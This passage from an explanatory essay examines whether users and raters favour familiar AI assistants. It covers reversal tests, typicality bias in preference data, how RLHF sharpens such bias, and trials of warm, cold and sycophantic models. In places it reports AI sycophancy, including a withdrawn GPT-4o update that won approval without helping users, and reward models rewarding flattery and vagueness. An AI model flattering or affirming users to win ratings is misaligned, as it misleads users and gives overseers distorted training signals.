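None of these studies isolates bias. Heckman points out that true state dependence can arise when people gain skills or information, and that even someone who plans far ahead may show it. A user who learns to write good prompts for a model by using it today is more likely to choose it tomorrow, and may be right to do so. These methods can help rule out the explanation that the old model suits people's tastes, but they are much less help in separating bias from the effort or expense of switching and from knowledge of a model's faults.

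### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias that needs no data on past choices. Someone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad should consider whether decreasing it would be good. If they think a decrease would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level is better than nearby levels above and below it. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

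Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence. Many people think it would do more harm than good to raise human intelligence by safe means, yet few of them would want to lower it. This implies that the present level is about right. Bostrom and Ord find this suspicious because a quantity can take many values, and only a few of them can be better than the values on either side.

The same test works for a model's warmth. If the assistant is now at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, a user who objects to both 5 and 7 must explain why 6 is best. A user who objects to 7 but would welcome 5 doesn't need to, since they don't favour the present level.

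Nearly everyone would find some amount of warmth excessive and some amount too little, so the best level must be somewhere in the middle, but this doesn't explain why the assistant should already be at it. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to include the best one. For example, we would expect a user to dislike both a warmth of 1 and a warmth of 10.

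One possible reason to think a model's current level of warmth is best is that somebody has already tuned it. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument for the size of the heart relative to the body, since natural selection would have weeded out worse ratios. Companies tune warmth too, using raters and feedback from users. But Bostrom and Ord also give reasons to doubt such arguments about evolution, and these mostly apply to warmth as well. Circumstances change, so a sweet tooth that was useful when food was scarce is now a liability, and a user who has moved from writing letters to debugging code may want less warmth than before. Trial and error may never reach the best value. And natural selection favours reproduction, which is different from living well. Similarly, a response can earn a thumbs-up without really helping the user, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

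A company also tunes a model for many people, so the result may not be best for any one of them. A user who has tried several levels and settled on 6 has a much stronger reason to prefer that level.

Risk is a weaker reason to prefer the familiar. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, and unexpected results can be good as well as bad. A user can often try a warmer setting for an afternoon and then go back, which limits the possible loss. Risk is a stronger reason if the company is about to withdraw the old version permanently.

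Switching costs may also justify staying at 6 even if 7 would be better in the long run. Bostrom and Ord compare this to the United States' reluctance to adopt the metric system. It is hard to weigh a one-off cost against a lasting benefit without relying on intuition, so they devised a second test that accounts for the cost.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord imagine a water supply contaminated with a poison that will cause mild brain damage and that nobody can remove. Scientists have a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the loss, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were at the start. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But if it is good to let intelligence rise now, it would also have been good to raise it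 by the same amount had there never been any poison.

Applied to warmth, the test has four steps:

1. The user thinks that an assistant at 5 or at 7 would be worse than the present one at 6.
2. Suppose a change elsewhere in the product is about to cool the assistant to 5. The user can add a standing instruction that makes it one point warmer and so keeps it at 6. Would that be a good idea?
3. Months later, the company undoes its change. With the instruction still in place, the assistant will rise to 7. Would it be better to delete the instruction and stay at 6?
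4. If the user answers yes at step 2 and no at step 3, there is a strong case that going from 6 to 7 would have been good in the first place.

The move from 6 to 7 at step 3 requires the same adjustment as the move the user originally opposed. A user who would accept it at step 3 can't argue that the original change was a bad idea because it required adjustment.

The user must say which level of warmth would be better, which may differ from what they would do. Many people would leave the instruction in place just because deleting it takes a moment, and we would learn nothing about warmth from that. In this test, the present level conflicts with whatever happens if nobody acts. Both are a kind of status quo, and people may favour either for no good reason.

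Some preferences for the present level pass both tests. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller. The change would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's current height. If average height were about to rise, it might make sense to prevent the increase. A preference for an assistant's current formatting could be justified in a similar way in an office whose other software expects answers in a fixed layout.

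The tests work best for a single quantity that can go up or down a little. Two models usually differ in many ways at once, so a user would have to consider warmth, length and formatting separately. Clarke (2016), a philosopher, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way of meeting its burden of proof. Even by Bostrom and Ord's account, a user's failing the test is only grounds for suspecting bias.

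### Attachment, and the value of what already exists

Attachment is harder to dismiss than the other defences. Bostrom and Ord concede that people who refuse to trade a mug they have just received may have grown fond of it, and that acting on this fondness isn't necessarily irrational. But they are concerned with ethical judgements, which a person can't settle by reporting what they like. What people like matters much more when they are choosing an assistant for themselves, so a user who would miss the old model has a real reason to keep it.

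Users who prefer a familiar model could still be mistaken about how much they would miss it. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people systematically overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. A user who expects to miss a model for a year might miss it for only a week. A company deciding for millions of users should count their attachment among the consequences of a change, but it can also misjudge how strong that attachment is.

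The political philosopher G. A. Cohen went further. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. They may also value it for its special relation to them. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given. *Question of Conservatism*, a 2008 blog post, quotes him as calling conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up value to keep valuable things. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book that contains the essay, describes the bias as non-absolute.

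If Cohen is right, someone can say "the new model is better, and I still want to keep this one" without making a mistake. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with people who wrongly judge an option to be better because it is the status quo, but this person judges the new model to be better.

Other philosophers doubt that the bias should be a principle. *Question of Conservatism* compares it to love, since nobody wants to exchange their family for a better one. The post attributes this to personal attachment, which it considers a fortunate distortion of our preferences, rather than to a special claim that existing things have on everyone. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of Cohen's examples are compatible with aiming for the most value, if we count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about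 the Valuable*, is more sympathetic. He distinguishes three ways to justify the intuition, finds problems with two, and suggests that the third, which he calls object-affecting conservatism, can solve them.

Cohen's view probably matters little for someone who uses an assistant only to tidy spreadsheets and cares only about the results. It matters more for someone who cares about a particular persona, although it is debatable whether a persona that runs in many copies at once is a particular thing in Cohen's sense. The view supports keeping a model more clearly than it supports keeping every setting unchanged, because an assistant that becomes slightly warmer may still be the same assistant.

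Cohen's conservatism gives a rater no reason to mark a familiar answer as better. A conservative in his sense accepts that the replacement may have more value, so someone who wants to keep an old model could consistently vote against it in a blind comparison. Attachment to a model can therefore be a good reason to keep it available and still cause errors in the data that developers use to train its successor.

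## Do raters favour familiar text, and what does training do with it?

Raters seem to prefer text that resembles common writing over equally useful text that doesn't. This is called typicality bias, and it is not the same as preferring the assistant they already use. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have this bias and that it helps explain why assistants repeat themselves. In their opening example, a user asks a model five times for a joke about coffee and gets the same pun about a mugging every time.

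The idea that raters favour familiar text draws on the mere-exposure effect and other findings from psychology. People tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process, and they examine information less critically when it fits what they already think.

### Measuring typicality

Zhang and colleagues needed a number for how typical an answer is. They took it from a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing but has had no training as an assistant. Given a prompt, a base model assigns a probability to any possible answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A high probability means that the answer resembles the writing the model learned from. They then assumed that

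reward = true usefulness + α × log-likelihood

Here the reward is how highly people rate the answer, and the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the base model assigns to it. The full formula also has a noise term, which doesn't affect what follows. A positive α means that people rate the more typical of two equally useful answers higher, while an α of zero means that typicality doesn't matter.

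Zhang and colleagues estimated α from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset made by the chip company Nvidia. Nvidia used one in-house model to write four answers to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 contractors in the United States then scored each answer separately, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues later paired answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness scores, which gave 6,874 pairs, and tested whether the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score.

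Raters did favour more typical answers. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. If one answer is more typical than the other by one standard deviation of such differences, it should win about 59 percent of the time, or about 9 percentage points more often than in an even contest. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as 17 to 19 points because they compare the win rate of an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival with that of an answer one standard deviation less typical.

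When Zhang and colleagues used 28,283 pairs, not just matched ones, and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was still between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also tested five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets, counting how often the preferred answer had the higher likelihood. The rate ranged from 51.6 to 61.7 percent, where 50 percent would mean no relationship. The margin of error with 2,500 pairs is about two points, so chance could explain the lowest figure but not most of the others.

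These checks are weaker evidence than the main test. Zhang and colleagues couldn't match the answers on correctness, so the preferred answers may have been more typical only because they were better. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4, not a person, judged the answers. The conference-submission version of *Verbalized Sampling* instead presents the same figures as evidence that base models already give a higher probability to the answers people prefer. The figures could mean that people like an answer because it is typical, or that base models give good answers a higher probability because they have learned from a lot of good writing.

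### Typical or just clear?

Matching on correctness removes only part of this problem. In HelpSteer, a correct answer includes the relevant facts and makes no errors. Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality if, for example, one is much easier to follow. Clear writing is probably also easier to predict, so raters who reward clarity could produce a positive α without any bias.

This possibility is plausible. The HelpSteer contractors scored coherence separately, which their instructions defined as consistency and clarity of expression, and those scores had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues later used a base model's perplexity as an automatic measure of coherence, and perplexity is another form of the average log-likelihood per token. So one team measured coherence with almost the same quantity that the other used to measure typicality. A next step would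 be to match the pairs on coherence too, since the scores are in the same dataset.

The likelihood also depends on how well an answer fits its prompt. Many HelpSteer prompts include a passage to summarise, rewrite or extract information from, and the average prompt is about 2,500 characters long. A summary that stays close to the passage is easier to predict and often better.

Length may matter as well. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a study of models that write and judge short stories, found that averaging over tokens can make short texts look unusual. The first few tokens are hard to predict, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored as extremely unpredictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini dealt with this by putting the prompt in front of each story before scoring it. Zhang and colleagues'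 formula also takes the prompt into account, but the opening of an answer may still be harder to predict than the rest. HelpSteer answers vary greatly in length, and the more detailed ones tended to get slightly higher helpfulness scores, so some of the apparent preference for typical text could be a preference for detail.

A single α is only an approximation, because it implies that an answer always gains from being more typical. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which generated text was worse when its likelihood was very high or very low.

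Clarity is less likely to explain a preference for familiar text when the text is a single word. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares the scores that ten reward models gave to individual words with how common those words are in English. All ten models gave higher scores to more common words when the prompt was built around the word "best", and seven did when it was built around "worst". Common words tend to be more positive, but adjusting for this did not remove the pattern. However, reward models usually start out as language models, so the pattern may come from the ordinary text they were trained on before any human ratings.

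### Typical of the web or familiar to the rater?

Even if α measures a bias, the bias isn't loyalty to an incumbent. A base model gives an answer the same likelihood whoever is reading it. If raters favoured what they are used to, those used to warm assistants and those used to terse ones would be biased towards different answers, but the formula assigns both groups the same bias. One model also wrote all the HelpSteer answers, so the raters couldn't favour one company's model over another's.

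The two kinds of familiarity overlap. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each later stage of training. They measured how surprising each family's stories were using the other family's base model. The later training made OLMo-2's stories 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24 to 25 percent less. If other kinds of writing change in the same way, a rater with typicality bias would tend to favour the writing of trained assistants in general, including the one they use.

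But part of each family's style was specific to that family. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much easier a story was to predict for a family's trained model than for its base model. They then subtracted the same measure for the other family, to remove whatever chatbots have in common. About two-thirds of the change across OLMo-2's training was specific to the family, compared with a little under half for Zephyr. A score like this, calculated for the assistant each rater uses every day, would come much closer to measuring familiarity with an incumbent than α does.

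### How training sharpens a preference

A modest leaning in the ratings can become a larger one in the finished model. In RLHF, a developer starts from a reference model and looks for new answer probabilities that maximise

expected reward − β × distance from the reference model

The distance is a quantity called KL divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. The developer chooses β. A large β keeps the new model close to the reference, and a small one lets it change more in pursuit of reward. Mathematicians know the best solution to this problem:

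new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

Zhang and colleagues put their formula for the reward into this solution, with the base model as the reference. The typicality part of the reward becomes exp(α × log(reference probability) / β), which is the same as the reference probability raised to the power α/β. The solution already contains the reference probability once, so the two combine to give

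new probability ∝ (reference probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β)

γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have no typicality bias, γ is 1. Any typicality bias raises γ above 1, and answers that were already common become more common.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and the two are equally useful, so the usefulness term cancels out. If α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.36 and 0.16, so the new shares are about 69 and 31 percent. If γ were 5, they would be about 88 and 12 percent.

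A less typical answer can overcome this if it is useful enough. It reaches an equal share when its usefulness exceeds the other answer's by (α + β) × log(60/40). If α and β are both 0.5, the required advantage is 0.41, and unbiased judges would choose the answer 60 percent of the time. Without typicality bias, the required advantage is only 0.20, and unbiased judges would choose the answer 55 percent of the time. The bias therefore matters most when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories.

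In the first example, the model would keep the 60–40 split even if α were zero, although people think the two answers are equally good. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that repeated the status quo questionnaire, show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference model's leanings carry over in this way even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They also consider maximising reward with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. In that case, if 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the model gives that answer every time. A model can therefore end up with a narrow range of answers even if its raters have no typicality bias.

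The estimate of 0.57 can't go directly into the formula for γ because the units don't match. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. For a 100-token answer, the sum is 100 times the average, so the matching α is 0.0057. With an illustrative β of 0.1, this gives a γ of 1.06 and turns a 60–40 split into 61–39. Using 0.57 without the conversion would give a γ of 6.7 and a split of 94–6.

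The correction depends on answer length, so no single γ applies to both short and long answers. A γ close to 1 can still matter. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-likelihood per token, one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other under the reference model, and a γ of 1.06 multiplies that ratio by another 1.8. The derivation is a good guide to the direction of the effect, but we can't determine its size from the published estimates.

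### Are raters the reason assistants repeat themselves?

Assistants do repeat themselves. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines the names that 20 models gave characters in their stories. Without measures to prevent repetition, two characters picked at random from the same set of stories had the same name 7.3 percent of the time on average. Elara and Elias were among the most common names.

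They list typicality bias among the causes, but their experiment did not test what caused the repetition. They also mention research that traced a recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. A model may repeat a name because the name appears often in its training data, whether or not any rater liked it.

The timing of the change also raises doubts about whether typicality bias in the comparisons is the main cause. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, almost all the fall in surprise came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they were trained on comparisons. After the comparison stage, the fall had shrunk slightly, from 9.2 to 7.0 percent for OLMo-2. If the bias were the main cause, we would expect that stage to make the stories more predictable still.

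However, Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite other studies that found most of the loss of variety occurs when models learn from preferences. Both findings could be right, because stories can become more alike without each becoming more predictable to an outside model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a similar problem to training models to follow instructions. When prompts required a choice among equally likely options, more than 94 percent of calls returned the same option. Raters may well contribute to this narrowing, but it isn't clear how much.

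### How reward models exaggerate a preference

The derivation above assumes that the reward model reproduces raters' leanings exactly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that reward models' leanings can be much stronger than raters'. They studied five features of answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. For example, one answer might describe the health benefits of exercise in a sentence and the other in a numbered list. They compared the reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people.

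The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations. They disagreed most often on vagueness and jargon (more than half the time) and least often on structure (about 15 percent of the time).

All four had learned from the same collection of preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from it. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, it was the preferred answer 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. On the new pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. So on average, people slightly disliked these features when the rewriting exaggerated them, but the reward model still favoured them.

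Training can amplify a preference even if the reward model learns it perfectly. If judges prefer structured answers 65.5 percent of the time, a structured answer scores 0.64 higher in a Bradley–Terry model. If nothing else differs, it has this advantage every time, although about a third of judges would choose the other answer. Training a model to score highly can then make it use lists almost everywhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but RLHF greatly amplified the difference.

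The 39.4 percent figure probably overstates how often reward models are wrong. With only three people voting on each pair, some majorities must have happened by chance. The answers were also artificial rewrites, and all the questions were in English and had no follow-up. But noise in the votes can't easily explain the difference between the two correlations, because noise would normally pull a correlation towards zero, not change its sign.

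Bharadwaj and colleagues did not study familiarity with a model, but length and structure are both part of an assistant's persona. If raters favour the formatting of the assistant they use at home, a reward model could exaggerate that preference in the same way.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem: raters sometimes have no stable preference to record. One person in their data saw the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

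To measure how often people rate inconsistently, researchers looked for cases in which one person had rated two very similar items, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, 19.9 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7 percent of 673 pairs were. The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency, because more than half of those pairs differed in ways that ought to affect the rating. Even among the pairs with the same meaning, about 29 percent differed by more than 15 points.

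In 44 cases in the PRISM data, a person gave clearly different scores to the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these, including the greeting, offered no real basis for a preference. In another 14, people could reasonably see the answer in more than one way. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

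Instability does not create a familiarity effect by itself. If people without a preference choose at random, their votes split more evenly as the dataset grows. But something minor, such as a familiar layout, may easily sway them. Suppose two models are equally good and 80 percent of the votes split evenly between them. The other 20 percent come from people who have no preference and pick whichever answer sounds familiar. If they are all used to model A, that model wins 60 percent of the votes.

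Ghafouri and colleagues found that unstable ratings can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Some of this may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Inattention could also explain unstable ratings, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks.

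Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether familiarity affects ratings, and their method would be a poor way to find out. A rater who always picks the answer that sounds like their usual assistant will make the same choice when the pair is repeated, and so will look reliable. The researchers acknowledge a similar limitation: their checks can't identify raters who understand "helpful" differently, as long as each is consistent.

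### Could the bias feed itself?

In principle, these effects could form a loop. People get used to the style of today's model, and some of them work as raters and favour answers written in that style. A reward model learns this preference and exaggerates it, so training makes the next model's style more pronounced. People then get used to the new model's style.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a broader loop, in which models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn them again from new data. It analyses WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models, in which the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The drop is consistent with models influencing their users, but a new version may also attract different people or tasks. And users could write different messages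 without changing which answers they prefer.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates the later rounds of the loop by repeatedly training simple statistical models on generated data selected by a biased filter. When new data replaced the old, a small subgroup disappeared completely with samples of 100 and 300 and almost disappeared with samples of 500. The subgroup shrank when the new data was added to the old.

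| Link in the loop | Closest measurement | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| People get used to a model's manner | Users' messages became less varied after new GPT versions (*The Lock-in Hypothesis*) | Whether their taste in answers changed |
| Raters favour the manner they are used to | Raters favoured typical text (Zhang and colleagues) | Whether the choice depends on which assistant a rater uses |
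| Reward models exaggerate the preference | Reward models exaggerated some stylistic preferences (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Whether they do the same for a familiar persona |
| Training passes it on to the next model | RLHF amplified a slight preference for length (earlier work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*) | Whether it amplifies a preference for a familiar persona |
| The effect grows over several rounds | Simulations only (*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*) | Whether it happens in successive chat assistants |

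The second link has the least direct evidence, but this is a loop about status quo bias only if that link holds. Without it, the rest of the evidence is about style in general.

Even if every link holds, whether the effect keeps growing depends on which model the developer uses as the reference. Suppose γ is 2 and an answer starts with a 60 percent share. If each finished model becomes the reference for the next, the share rises to 69, 84 and then 96 percent over three rounds. If the developer goes back to the same base model each time, and raters' bias stays the same, the share stays at 69 percent after the first round. Real development may fall between these cases, because a new base model may have learned partly from text that earlier assistants wrote.

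Raters could also weaken the loop if they are tired of a model's stock phrases, because their votes would push the next model away from those phrases. The preferences of raters who use different assistants may also cancel out. If models A and B are equally good, and half the raters favour A's style while the other half favour B's just as strongly, each model will win half the votes.

The loop is more plausible when most raters use the same assistant, or when they spend weeks reading one company's answers under a long contract. In the second case, habit could only lead raters to favour the answer that sounds more like the company's usual style, which would make that style harder to change.

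## Does using an assistant make people prefer it?

People often like the assistant they use every day, but they may have chosen it because they liked it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users of AI chat products, recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher than those who had come from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this partly to habit. But people who have already left one product may be harder to please, and some who started with ChatGPT and disliked it will have stopped using it.

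Researchers have to assign people to assistants at random to separate these explanations. Several teams have now run such experiments, with people using their assigned assistant for days or weeks.

### A month with a warm or a cold model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B. The versions ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed simulated emotions, talked as if it had lived a life, and acted as if it cared about its relationship with the user.

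The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it processed text. They had trained the vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. The five versions, from warmest to coldest, came from adding the whole vector, adding half of it, leaving the model unmodified, subtracting half, and subtracting the whole vector. In simulated tests, asking a steered model to act more like a tool or more like a close friend hardly changed its manner, so participants couldn't easily adjust their version to suit themselves.

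Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK policy. Half had a version that remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. About 91 percent of those who started the conversations finished the study, and the dropout rate did not differ between groups.

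In the first session, the two warm versions scored 11 points higher for engagingness than the two cold ones. By the twentieth, their lead was 4 points. The warm versions lost 0.17 points a session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. At that rate the lead would disappear after about 30 sessions, but the trial was too short to show whether it would.

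More warmth was not always better. The half-strength warm version was the most engaging, and people liked the full-strength one less.

### Loyalty, boredom or a new standard

Ratings of the cold versions rose while ratings of the warm versions fell, so neither loyalty to whatever people used nor boredom with repetition can alone explain both changes. The rise looks like mere exposure and the fall looks like habituation, though both groups had the same number of sessions. Liking that rises and then falls could explain both results if it peaks sooner for a warm persona. That is plausible, since jokes and displays of feeling are more striking than plain answers, but Kirk and colleagues didn't test it.

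People may also have changed the standard they were judging by. Someone used to an ordinary chatbot might at first find the cold version abrupt and the warm one a pleasant surprise. A few weeks later, they may be comparing each conversation with other recent ones, which would move the ratings of both versions towards the middle. They might still prefer the warm version just as strongly if they could try both. Because each participant used only one version, the ratings can't show whether people's tastes or their standards changed.

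Earlier experience could also help explain why moderate warmth did best. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at 0.28 on the steering scale, where 0 is the unmodified Llama and 1 is the warmest version. The favourite version, at 0.5, was fairly close to what people would already have met elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues compare the dislike of the warmest version to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel with robots that look almost human, but some of that dislike could come from unfamiliarity.

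Helpfulness ratings for the warm and cold versions did not converge. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people came to enjoy talking to a warm model less but still found it as useful as before. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two versions' helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points on average and so had almost no room to converge. The result does show that people can find a model more engaging without finding it more helpful.

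A developer who compared these versions in a single session would have found the warm ones leading by nearly three times as much as they did a month later. Kirk and colleagues argue that the short-term preferences typically used in training therefore overstate people's lasting approval of warmth. Paid raters and arena voters also judge brief exchanges, so their preferences are probably closer to those from the first session than to those from the twentieth. However, many of them have used chatbots for years, so some of the novelty may already have worn off. The warm versions still led on engagingness at the end of the month, so a single-session test would have picked the same winner on that measure.

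### Enjoying it less and missing it more

Every Friday, participants also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may reflect the approaching loss more than a steadily growing attachment.

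Participants' sadness at parting grew with both the warm and cold versions, but their enjoyment fell with the warm versions and rose with the cold ones. Their sense of being understood by the model and connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions.

People varied widely around these averages. Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by how their own ratings changed. About 45 percent came to like the model more and also became sadder to leave it, while 18 percent went down on both. Another 14 percent liked it more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23 percent liked it less but became sadder to leave it, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with warm versions of the model than with cold ones.

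At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. Kirk and colleagues found that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool but did not assign people to them at random, so this comparison is only suggestive.

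The researchers did randomise the versions within each group. After a month, people who had used a warm version scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 on interest in seeking AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one. Among people who had talked to the model once, they found no such difference a month later.

Users may become more reluctant to lose a model without enjoying it more, just as the students who kept their pens didn't find pens any more attractive. A company that tracked only how engaging users found a warm model might expect them to accept a replacement more readily over the months, even as some became sadder to lose it.

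### Does agreement wear off too?

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's habit of affirming what users already think, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o or were in a control group with no assigned AI. One version was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged the user's views, but all three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. Each participant with an assigned AI had twelve conversations, with no memory carried over between them.

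Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their AI and from close friends and family. Friends and family were rated higher, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks, with little sign that it grew with use, so it could reflect a lasting first impression.

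Participants felt more understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral AI as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper for the sycophantic one. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the sense of being understood declined. Perhaps people tire of a model that acts like a friend sooner than they tire of one that agrees with them. The two experiments don't cleanly separate the effects of warmth and agreement, because making the steered models warmer also made them more sycophantic.

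Ibrahim and colleagues also asked a different group of 500 people to have short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The version a person tried first had no detectable advantage.

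Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different result in a study of 1,500 people making decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. After a decision, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later decision, with a real chance that their answer would count. Extra sycophancy made the chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that it made people less likely to want the same chatbot again.

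The results may differ because the studies had different starting points. Conlon and Schwardmann began with an ordinary chatbot that was already sycophantic and made it more so. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their sycophantic version with one whose validating language they had removed. People may like some agreement without wanting more and more of it, much as they preferred moderate warmth to the highest level. The tasks also differed, and someone dividing an investment probably needs less reassurance than someone thinking of ending a friendship.

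### When every group grows closer

People might also become attached to an assistant because it is personalised, since a model that has information about them may be harder to replace. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this over five days. Each of 992 people talked to one of three chatbots about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One chatbot remembered earlier conversations, one had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and one had no personal information.

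Closeness to the chatbot averaged around 4.2 and rose in every group, by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the last. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points a session. None of these increases differed detectably between the groups. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model.

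Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to repeated exposure. This is likely, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the increases could have come from answering the same questionnaire five days in a row. Five days may also be too short for people to tire of a persona.

In a smaller but longer study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional support companion for 14 days. The participants' ratings of its helpfulness rose, but the companion learned from their corrections, so it may actually have become more helpful. The study also had no control group.

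### Choosing AI over people

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether talking to an AI makes people more willing to confide in one. In a trial with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both AI and humans.

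The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The change depended on what people had talked about:

| Assigned topic | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
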